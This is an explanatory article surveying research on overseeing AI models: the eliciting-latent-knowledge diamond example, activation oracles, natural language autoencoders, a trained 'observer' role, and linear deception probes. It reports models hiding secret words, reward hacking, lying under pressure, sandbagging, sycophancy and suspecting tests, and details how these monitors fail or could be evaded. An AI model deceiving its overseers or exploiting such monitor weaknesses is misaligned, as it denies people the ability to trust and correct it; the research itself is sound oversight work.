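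Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location into words. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows how each would answer in four invented cases.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
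|---|---|---|---|
| The door stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | Yes |
| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| The thief corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect unknown to people, and takes the diamond | No | Yes | No |

The reporters give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly, so training on those cases doesn't favour the honest one. Adding cases like the last one would favour the human simulator, because people would label them wrongly. If 50 of 10,000 training labels were wrong in this way, the human simulator would match all 10,000 and the direct translator only 9,950.

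The reporters disagree in the last case only because the predictor has learned something about cameras that people don't know. The problem arises where the overseer is weaker than the agent. If an overseer could infer everything the predictor inferred from the same video and actions, the two reporters would always agree, and it wouldn't matter which one training had produced.

### Better labels and penalties

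One response is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person could operate the building, try to fool the observers, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer will be penalized in training. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, will get a perfect score. It will still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

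AI assistants could teach people about the transistors, perhaps through amplification or debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and work well. Even so, training a network to acquire some kinds of knowledge may take far fewer resources than building an assistant that can explain them. For example, a future system that predicts how proteins fold might need far fewer resources than one that could explain why. Training might then produce a simulator of the best-informed team that developers can assemble, which would fail wherever the predictor knew more than that team.

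Another response is to penalise complexity. This might favour the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of the person stays the same size. A predictor that represents the world as atoms or fields needs a longer dictionary than one that represents it as solid objects, and at some point simulating the person becomes simpler than translating.

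The simulator also needs the finished video, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can then answer before the translator.

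Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computation, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They leave open whether someone could design training questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage. They also consider checking the reporter's answers for suspicious patterns across many cases, but a bad reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent.

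None of this shows that training will produce a human simulator. The report rejects any strategy that could fail on a plausible predictor, however unusual. Its authors find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. Researchers now call this easy-to-hard generalisation. In 2026 Anthropic was still comparing methods that rely on it, and expected most of them to face further difficulties.

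### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of a target model. Each oracle begins as a copy of its target, so it is the same size. The researchers run the target on some text and record its activations at one or more tokens. They then write the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question in ordinary language. As the oracle processes the prompt, they add the recorded activations to its own, near the start of its stack of layers:

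h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the target's activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds the result to h. For example, with two numbers instead of several thousand, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5, and v be (0, 200). Rescaled to length 5, v becomes (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The researchers first tried replacing h, as earlier work had done, but at this layer the activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

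The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle must answer | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 64,000 | How the target has to behave, such as its tone or personality | The instructions at the start of the target's conversation |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement true | Labels in seven existing datasets |
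| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words come just before or after the recorded tokens | The text itself |

Someone with the full text and some general knowledge could give nearly all of these answers, so the training resembles the first three cases in the diamond example. Whether an oracle can report something that is in the target but not in the text depends on how well it generalises from this training.

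### Secret words and bad advice

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four tasks, three of which use models that other researchers designed to hide something. In the Taboo task, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each hint at a secret word but never state it. Other versions of Gemma tailor their answers to the user's gender but deny knowing it. A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows instructions written in code and won't reveal them. For the fourth task, Karvonen's team trained six models to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, and an auditing agent had to find out what the training had changed.

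The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It recovered the coded instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. It also did best on the gender task. The strongest black-box method, which had the target complete a sentence such as "The secret is…", beat the oracle only on the coded instructions. On the bad-advice task, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after the training. With the oracle's help, the auditing agent scored 2 out of 5, which means that it identified the subject of the advice. It got the same score with an earlier white-box method that required tuning for each task. It could hardly have scored higher, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its subject, and that model did so in only 18% of answers.

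These results are impressive, since the secret word appears nowhere in the text and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. But the oracle got the Taboo word wrong about four times in five, and it had not been trained to express uncertainty, so its wrong answers look the same as its right ones. The researchers also trained each oracle on a version of the target from before it acquired its secret, and an overseer inspecting a new model may have no such version.

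In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, such as that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. They gave the models only a name and asked the oracle about the person. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The facts were in the weights and not in the prompt, so someone reading the text could not have recovered them. But the open models could answer more than 80% of such questions themselves, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what an honest target would have said.

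An oracle can also report more than the target knows. In a summary of the work, Anthropic describes a target that has noticed several clues about a user but has not put them together. The oracle might combine the clues itself and report that the target thinks the user is Irish. An overseer would then judge the agent by the oracle's conclusion.

### Reading the state or the words around it

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tried the published oracles for Qwen3 on tasks closer to what an overseer might want, mostly with models not trained to keep a secret. They found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong. In 77 readings taken while the model worked through problems in mathematics, physics and logic, a judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as generic. An example of a generic answer is that the model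 was uncertain about its calculations.

When the oracle did give details, it often confabulated, meaning that it produced fluent, specific answers that the activations don't support. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the same work, gives the example of a problem about arranging plates, where the oracle's answer was that the model was thinking about the letters of "BANANA". On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

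Correct answers can be misleading too. An oracle is trained mostly to predict words near the recorded tokens, so it can answer by reconstructing the nearby text and paraphrasing it. If the model has just written about modular arithmetic, the oracle may report that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic without having detected any uncertainty. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion, and an overseer who has the transcript learns nothing new from it.

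The oracle may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the activations. The researchers asked it about conversations in which Qwen avoided questions on subjects that are censored in China. The oracle detected the censorship in five of nine tests when it was given the activations, and in seven when it was not. It was a copy of Qwen, so it had already learned the censored facts, and its training as an oracle seems to have made it less likely to avoid them.

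To separate reading from guessing, an experimenter can keep the words the same, change the model's internal state, and see whether the answer changes. Jakkli and colleagues did this with problems that were either complete or missing crucial information. For example, one version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its floor area. They recorded activations at 54 neutral fragments from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". In one condition, the model was working on the complete problem, and in another, it was working on the incomplete one but the researchers forced it to produce the same words at that point.

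If the oracle was reading the model's state, it should have reported missing information more often when information was missing. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the forced incomplete ones, and gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 pairs. The figure rose to 78% when the model wrote its own words about the incomplete problem, but its words then no longer matched those in the complete case. The oracle did not correctly name what was missing in any of the 54 cases.

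This is good evidence that the oracle relied on the words, but it doesn't show that the activations contained the answer. The forced words came from a solution that was going well, so the activations at those tokens may have represented the gap only faintly. The control would be stronger if another method could find the gap in the same activations. Jakkli and colleagues made such a comparison when they tested whether a user's stated preference had influenced the model, in cases where its reasoning never mentioned the user. A probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.77, and the oracle reached at most about 0.60. They scored the probe on its own training examples, so the real difference is probably smaller.

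They also asked the oracle why the model was about to stop and reconsider. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, only about 5% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. In 15 cases, they rewrote the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, but didn't change the words whose activations they had recorded. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, but each time it repeated a keyword that appeared just before those words.

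The same oracles could sometimes detect a state that the text did not reveal. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" pattern to the model's activations, the model still wrote normally about its day, and a language model given its reply detected nothing unusual. The oracle described the model as contemplating the mysteries of the sea. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour may also leave a strong, uniform pattern in its activations, which would help explain why oracles did much better on the Taboo task than on ordinary reasoning.

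*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports an attempt to fix these faults by changing the training data. The new oracles learn from text written by the target itself, so that the target's activations are more likely to contain the answer, and from questions chosen so that text inversion doesn't help. The researchers found modest reductions in vagueness and hallucination. In a post about the same work, they call the gains in capability marginal but say the new oracles are considerably easier to use.

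### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Another approach needs no questions with known answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* points out that nobody can directly check a description of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. The researchers therefore train a second model to rebuild the activation from its description. If the second model succeeds, the description must have carried a lot of information about the activation.

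Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the two parts the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Both begin as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only its earlier layers. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text z, and the reconstructor turns z into a new list of numbers, R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between h and R(z). The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

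FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score would be just as high if the two models were using a private code, so the researchers altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

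They also edited descriptions to test whether the target's behaviour would change to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which numbers to choose, so this is fairly strong evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

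Many of the individual claims were still false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) cites figures showing that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims recurred more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for verifying single claims. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

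They followed this advice when Opus 4.6 used a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and they referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. A separate map of which internal features affected the answer confirmed the early calculation. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

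*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether good reconstruction is evidence that an autoencoder's claims are accurate. Before the main training, a verbalizer learns to write by imitating another model's guesses about what the target is thinking, which in practice are mostly descriptions of the text. The experimenters trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another on guesses that they had asked Claude to make false. The two reconstructed activations about equally well, with FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims and 0.7% of the second's were plausible.

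So a reconstructor can learn to use false statements almost as well as true ones, as long as they vary regularly with the activation. A simpler explanation is that much of the score may come from the last word of the text, which the descriptions usually quoted correctly. Training removed useless material. When the experimenters ended every initial guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds. But training had no similar tendency to remove falsehoods, and for the usual autoencoder the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and its autoencoders were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so it isn't clear how far this result extends to larger models.

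### Checking a belief that nobody can see

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to the problem in the diamond example when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Because no one can directly check whether the model has that suspicion, they changed things that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They made test questions more realistic, adjusted the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and compared tests with ordinary use.

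The descriptions generally changed in the expected direction. The researchers took descriptions at 50 tokens from each transcript and counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any of them did. They counted two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. But in a blackmail scenario, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes anything.

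Text inversion is very close to what a human simulator does. In both cases, the reader recovers the network's input and infers an answer from it, ignoring what the network had computed. Jakkli and colleagues provide evidence that training can produce this shortcut, while the Taboo and pirate results show that it doesn't account for everything an oracle reports. None of these results show whether an oracle would repeat people's mistakes, because the labels in its training were mostly correct. Researchers could test this by having people label cases that include tampering they can't see, then checking whether the oracle gives the true answer or the labelers' answer.

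A secret word, a user's gender and the suspicion of being tested are all things people have words for. Christiano and colleagues worried most about predictors whose knowledge doesn't correspond neatly to any human concept. The autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained, and nobody has shown whether the rest is just noise or includes knowledge that is hard to put into words.

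In all these experiments, the researchers either knew the right answer or could predict which way it should change. They could do this even though the oracles were as large as their targets, because they had planted the secrets or designed the comparisons themselves. To run the same-words test on the diamond's guard, someone would need two plans that lead to the same video and would have to know which one involved tampering.

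## Does reading well depend on the reader's size or on its access?

Every activation oracle in those experiments began as a copy of its target, so it had the target's size and a built-in familiarity with the target's internals. An overseer has to grow along with its agent if size matters most, but a small overseer might do well if access matters more, as long as it shares the agent's network or learns to read it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tries to separate the two effects. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior, then trained two larger models, which did not have Qwen's weights, on the same examples.

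### Adding an observer to the conversation

A chat model's input has labelled roles, such as user and assistant. The researchers added two more, one for questions about the assistant and one, called the observer, for the answers. A question can come after a user's message, about what the assistant will do, or after a reply, about what the assistant did. The assistant never sees these exchanges. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations.

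In the first stage of training, the observer learned from about 50,000 written answers. Half were predictions. The researchers sampled five replies to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions whose answers had to fit at least four of them, such as which phrase the assistant would open with. For the other half, the researchers told the assistant to adopt one of 500 hidden traits, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and Haiku wrote a question and answer about the reply. They then removed the instruction, so the observer had to explain the reply without it. The answers are noisy, and about 15% of those about hidden traits quote a different reply.

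In the second stage, the observer reasoned before answering and earned a reward for accuracy. One task asked how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the prompt changed in a particular way. The researchers made the change, sampled ten replies and counted the number k that showed the behaviour. If the observer's estimate was p, its reward was

1 − (p − y)², where y = (k + ½) / 11

If two of the ten replies show the behaviour, y is about 0.23, so an estimate of 20% scores 0.999 and one of 90% scores 0.55. In the other task, the observer had to pick out the description of its own assistant's reply from descriptions of replies by four other models.

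This training adjusts weights that the assistant also uses, so the assistant could lose skills or change so much that the observer learned to describe an assistant that no longer existed. To limit this, the researchers interleaved the training with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes replies as the assistant and learns to match the original model's probabilities for each word. Benchmark scores mostly stayed within a few points of the original, but the assistant's behaviour changed more than those scores suggest. When the researchers drew fresh replies to 120 training prompts, only 70% of the prediction answers and 34% of the hidden-trait answers still applied. Haiku had based each hidden-trait answer on a single reply, so ordinary variation between replies probably explains part of the hidden-trait mismatch, but the replies had also become noticeably shorter.

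### Five tests of misconduct

The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that its training had not covered:

- **Sycophancy.** The assistant judges whether someone was in the wrong, for instance for not tipping on a takeaway order, and may switch sides when the user gives an opinion.
- **Lying under pressure.** The assistant answers a chemistry or biology question from a user who claims to be planning harm. The test counts an answer as a lie if it differs from the one the assistant normally gives, whether or not the normal answer is correct.
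- **Reward hacking.** A coding agent faces tests that no honest solution can pass, and may rig its code to pass them.
- **False claims.** The assistant says that it is human or that it has run code.
- **Value leakage.** The assistant estimates a quantity, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The observer must say whether the estimate would shift if a high answer sent money to a bad cause.

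Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random case of misconduct higher than a random innocent case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average over the five tests.

| Who judges the conversation | Uses Qwen's weights? | Trained on the observer's examples? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Yes | Yes | 0.907 |
| The assistant itself, after similar training in its own role | Yes | Yes | 0.877 |
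| The assistant, after general training in honesty | Yes | No | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger model that reads the transcript | No | No | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | Yes | No | 0.796 |
| Untrained Qwen, reading the transcript as a document | Yes | No | 0.793 |
| The assistant, asked directly | Yes | No | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger model | No | Yes | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model | No | Yes | 0.647 |

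The observer's lead over honesty training is fragile. With an extra prompt that asks for honest answers, the honesty-trained assistant averages 0.884 across the five tests. Most of the remaining gap comes from value leakage, where it scores 0.767 and the observer scores 0.890. On the other four tests, both average about 0.91. The reward-hacking test has only 20 cases of each kind. Of the 400 possible pairs, the observer ordered six wrongly, for a score of 0.985, and the honesty-trained assistant ordered 14 wrongly, for 0.965. A few different cases could reverse that result, and the test counts for a fifth of the average.

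For all these scores, the researchers made each model answer at once, without reasoning, and measured the probability it gave to each option. When the models can reason first and then state a percentage, the observer scores 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scores 0.822. The second stage of training raised the observer's score in this setting from 0.719, but the first stage alone seems to account for the 0.907. The researchers suspect that stated percentages are too coarse to rank cases well. That may be right, but the observer still scores about the same as an outsider when both can reason.

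### Is access what made the difference?

The researchers infer that access to internals helps, since the two larger models were trained on the same examples and did far worse. But lack of access can't explain why those models also did worse than GLM-5.3, which had neither Qwen's weights nor that training.

Readers don't need activations to suspect an assistant that claims to be a human player of an online game, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on the false-claims test from the transcripts. Inkling-Small never exceeded 0.63 at any of the three training settings in the paper's appendix, and Nemotron never reached 0.60. A capable model that does little better than guess on such cases has a problem other than missing activations. It may have learned the new role badly, or the training may have damaged its judgment. On half of the value-leakage questions, Inkling-Small didn't reliably put its probability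 on the permitted answers. GLM-5.3 may also just be a better judge than the other two, so the useful comparison would be with the same two models before training.

Size is also an ambiguous measure here. Nemotron has 120 billion weights but uses only about 12 billion of them for any one word (the "A12B" in its full name), fewer than the 27 billion in Qwen. On lying under pressure, the test that most resembles catching a lie, the outsider Inkling-Small scored 0.851, higher than the observer's 0.814.

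Access to its own activations didn't help untrained Qwen, which scored slightly lower when asked about its own conversation than when it read the same conversation as a document.

The activation oracle is a closer comparison to the observer than the larger models are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle and its target as one chat model with two different adapters, which are small sets of added weights, so the oracle was as large as the observer and nearly identical to it. Training data doesn't explain the gap between them either. When the researchers trained an oracle on the observer's first-stage examples, its mean score was 0.817, against 0.849 for the usual oracle on the same tests, which used replies from the observer-trained assistant. The remaining difference is how each gets its information. The observer gets the words, plus the network's states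 through the connections the network normally uses, while the oracle gets only recorded activations.

The oracle did best on one task, which was to predict features of Qwen's reply, such as its opening words or the example it would name, given only the user's prompt. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer, 48% for GLM-5.3, and 43% for a larger model trained on the observer's examples. This is decent evidence that Qwen's internals contain information about what it is about to do. But the oracle's training had included predicting Qwen's replies, which explains part of its lead over GLM-5.3.

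### Readers that already know the code

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared readers on questions about the internals themselves. They hypothesized that a model trained to explain its own computations would do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them, which they call the privileged access hypothesis. For each target model, they trained a copy to act as the explainer and left the target unchanged.

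In one task, the explainer received a feature, which is a pattern in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. It was trained to reproduce existing automatic labels. The table gives two scores out of 100. The first is a judge model's rating of how well the descriptions matched the labels for new features. The second measures how well descriptions of ordinary activations, which have no labels, predict where in a text the pattern will appear.

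| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its close predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

A 70B model, with almost nine times as many weights as the target, read the target worse than the target read itself. The larger model's activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needs a conversion from the target's lists to its own. The researchers tried starting with a random conversion and with one already fitted to line up the two models' activations on the same text. Fitting it first closed over four-fifths of the gap on features and somewhat more than half on ordinary activations. Much of the 70B model's difficulty therefore came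 from translating the activations, as Christiano had expected for an outside explainer. The target also needed less data to learn to read itself. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35%.

Llama-3-8B did as well as the target, so any reader with similar activations has the advantage. The reader's general ability also matters. When Li and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-2-9B as the target, it scored 43 on its own features, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.

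In the other two tasks, the explainer predicted how an experiment would change the target's answer. In the first, the researchers replaced one of the target's activations, for example swapping one from a sentence about Paris for one from a sentence about Rome. In the second, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. Qwen3-8B gave exact predictions of its own results 64% of the time in the first task and 83% in the second, compared with 54% and 58% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same questions. When Llama was the target, it outscored Qwen by about seven points in each task. Before training, Qwen scored 5% and 9%, so these models too had to learn to use whatever access they had.

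One control suggests that a large part of Qwen3-8B's advantage in explaining itself came from reacting as the target would, which doesn't require reading a recorded state. The researchers trained explainers for the Paris-and-Rome task without giving them the replacement activation. Qwen still got 60% right about itself and kept more than half of its lead over Llama, even though Llama did receive the activation. Both models had the sentence, and Qwen could process it with the same weights as its target.

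Size does help when the reader and the target come from different model families. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested Qwen readers of different sizes on Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest, with 14 billion weights, did best on every measure. Models reading their own activations were still generally stronger than readers from another family. However, a Qwen reader with only 4 billion weights recovered a substantial amount of information from Gemma-3-12B, a target three times its size. The measures compare the reader's words with a reference text, so they don't show that a small reader could recover something the larger model was concealing.

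### When a stranger does just as well

Karvonen and colleagues, who had found no benefit from activation-reading tools, also found no sign that models have privileged access to themselves. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. One copy of each model learned from about 24,000 claims about itself, and another learned from the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model that had only the transcript and no special training, did about as well as any of the four trained copies or slightly better.

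The hint experiment by Li and colleagues tested a narrow version of this task with nearly the same pair of models, so the two results conflict. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. The effect may be fragile, or a wide range of questions may require so much general learning about the target that 24,000 examples are too few to also learn a subtler signal. Barez and colleagues cite another negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

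The answer probably depends on what the reader is asked. A model has a clear advantage in answering questions about its own internal parts, but a capable outside reader can often work out from the text why the model misread a function or invented a file name. Oversight is hardest when the text contains no clues to the cause. The prompt-edit experiments provide little evidence about those cases because they cover only causes that someone can find by editing the prompt.

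### Inspection, or a better explanation?

If the observer has the same weights that produced a conversation and receives all of it, the network recomputes the states it was in when it replied, and the observer can use them. The main tests only approximated this, because the original assistant wrote the replies and a network with the observer's adapter then processed them. In the reward-hacking test, the researchers also left out the agent's earlier steps, so the recomputed states could not be the ones in which it acted. Half of the first-stage training was even further from the original conditions. After the researchers removed the instruction to behave like a museum educator, the network no longer had the state that led to the reply, and the observer could only infer the trait from the words.

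Shared weights also help in a simpler way. To judge whether the user's opinion swayed the assistant on tipping, the observer can consider how it would have answered itself. Because the two models are nearly identical, it could do this without looking at the assistant's state.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* does not settle whether reading well depends on the reader's size or on its access. The paper notes that the observer was rewarded only for matching visible behaviour, so it may have learned to model the assistant as any predictor would. It suggests changing the assistant's internal states directly and checking whether the observer's answers change to match. Without such a test, the observer is best described as a source of better-trained explanations, because nobody has shown how far it relies on its access to the computation, and the person who asks still receives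 a statement from the assistant's own network. The tests also covered only questions with a fixed set of answers, so the accuracy of the observer's longer explanations is unknown.

### What the training did to the assistant

After training the observer, the researchers collected new replies from the changed assistant and repeated the tests. The observer's average score fell from 0.907 to 0.899, while every other method's rose. Asking the assistant directly went from 0.776 to 0.892, the activation oracle from 0.796 to 0.849 and GLM-5.3 from 0.828 to 0.848. The gains were mainly on sycophancy, lying under pressure and value leakage, and most methods got worse on reward hacking and false claims. The assistant misbehaved about as often as before, or slightly less.

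The researchers propose three explanations. The misconduct may have become more obvious in the text, the habit of accurate reporting may have spread to the assistant, or the assistant's internal states may have become easier to read. The small gain for GLM-5.3 counts somewhat against the first explanation. A comparison on sycophancy supports the third, since general honesty training left the oracle's score at 0.64 while observer training raised it to 0.83. However, different assistants produce different test cases, which could account for part of any change.

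Training the assistant to report in its own role also made it easier to monitor on average, but it lowered the oracle's score for detecting invented code runs from 0.858 to 0.684. With a separate observer, the score was 0.854.

### An overseer with the agent's own weights

An observer made from the agent may share its faults. If Qwen wrongly judges that a patch works, the observer will probably make the same mistake, but an outside reviewer might not. This is tolerable in informed oversight, where the overseer mainly has to know what the agent knows. The problem is worse if the shared network can't report something it represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines such blind spots in oracles built from copies of their targets, where an activation can contain a concept that the oracle doesn't name.

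Shared aims would be more dangerous, because the observer might conceal the same things as the agent. The researchers can reply that they rewarded the observer only for accuracy, never for pleasing the user or making the assistant look good. Some of the 500 traits involved deliberate dishonesty, so the observer's training included describing a dishonest assistant. The observer also exposed a false claim about running code that the assistant kept defending, and it did better than a similarly trained assistant that reported on itself in the first person.

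But in those training examples the dishonesty came from an instruction that the observer didn't receive. An aim that training had built into the weights would be present in both roles. The network could then answer truthfully where researchers can check and falsely elsewhere, and earn the same reward as an honest observer, just as the human simulator and the direct translator earn the same score in the diamond example. The researchers didn't test models with such hidden objectives. They accept that the assistant's tendencies might spread to the observer, since training the observer clearly affected the assistant. They also advise developers not to reward the assistant based on the observer's reports, because that could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

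GLM-5.3 is much less likely to share an aim that arose in Qwen's training, and it scored only 0.08 lower. A developer could run both GLM-5.3 and the observer and have people investigate the conversations on which they disagree. That would miss cases where the observer concealed the assistant's misconduct and GLM-5.3 found nothing wrong in the transcript.

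## Can an overseer use internal signals it does not understand?

Activation oracles and observers describe an agent's internal states in words, and someone then has to decide whether to believe the description. An overseer can also use those states to detect problems without learning what they mean. It can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as deception, from the agent's activations. Or it can use mechanistic anomaly detection, which means recording how the agent's computation normally produces good results and stopping the agent whenever a result comes about in some other way. Neither method requires the overseer to follow the agent's reasoning, so both might work for an overseer much weaker than the agent.

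### A weighted sum and a threshold

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. For a list of activations x, a list of weights w and a constant b,

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Training adjusts w and b until the labelled positive examples score high and the others score low.

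Suppose a probe for false claims uses three activations, with w = (0.5, −1, 2), b = −1 and τ = 0.5. While the coding agent writes that all the tests passed, its activations are (2, 1, 1.5). The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, adding b gives 2, and the score is 0.88, which is above τ, so the alarm goes off. In another session the activations are (2, 1, 0.2). The weighted sum plus b is −0.6 and the score is 0.35, which is below τ, so there is no alarm. Only the third activation changed, and the overseer doesn't need to know what it represents. A real probe uses thousands of activations and usually combines its scores over many tokens.

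Probes became popular between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a network's activations contained information such as the length of a sentence. Barez and colleagues caution against reading too much into the presence of information in a network, since the network may not be using it. An overseer that only needs an alarm can still use a probe in that case, as long as the activations remain correlated with the property of interest in new situations.

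### Training a probe to detect deception

Training a deception probe requires correctly labeled examples of a model deceiving people and of it being honest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), got these examples by telling a model to be either deceptive or honest. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the method and test it on another model in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

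Each training pair uses one factual statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. One version instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other instructs it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply instead of letting the model write its own. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe trains on "The blue whale is the" but not on the ending that makes the sentence true or false. The statement's words are the same in both versions, so the probe has to learn what the instruction changed inside the model.

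Although the probe was trained on simple facts, its AUROC was above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But AUROC only measures how well a detector ranks deceptive answers above honest ones. A usable detector also needs a threshold that few honest answers exceed, and the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Later work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect whether a model is recalling facts or making things up.

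Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. They also trained probes on instructions describing particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for some of the tests.

| Test | Original instructions | Best instructions for that test |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model has to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
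| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberately doing badly on an evaluation | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

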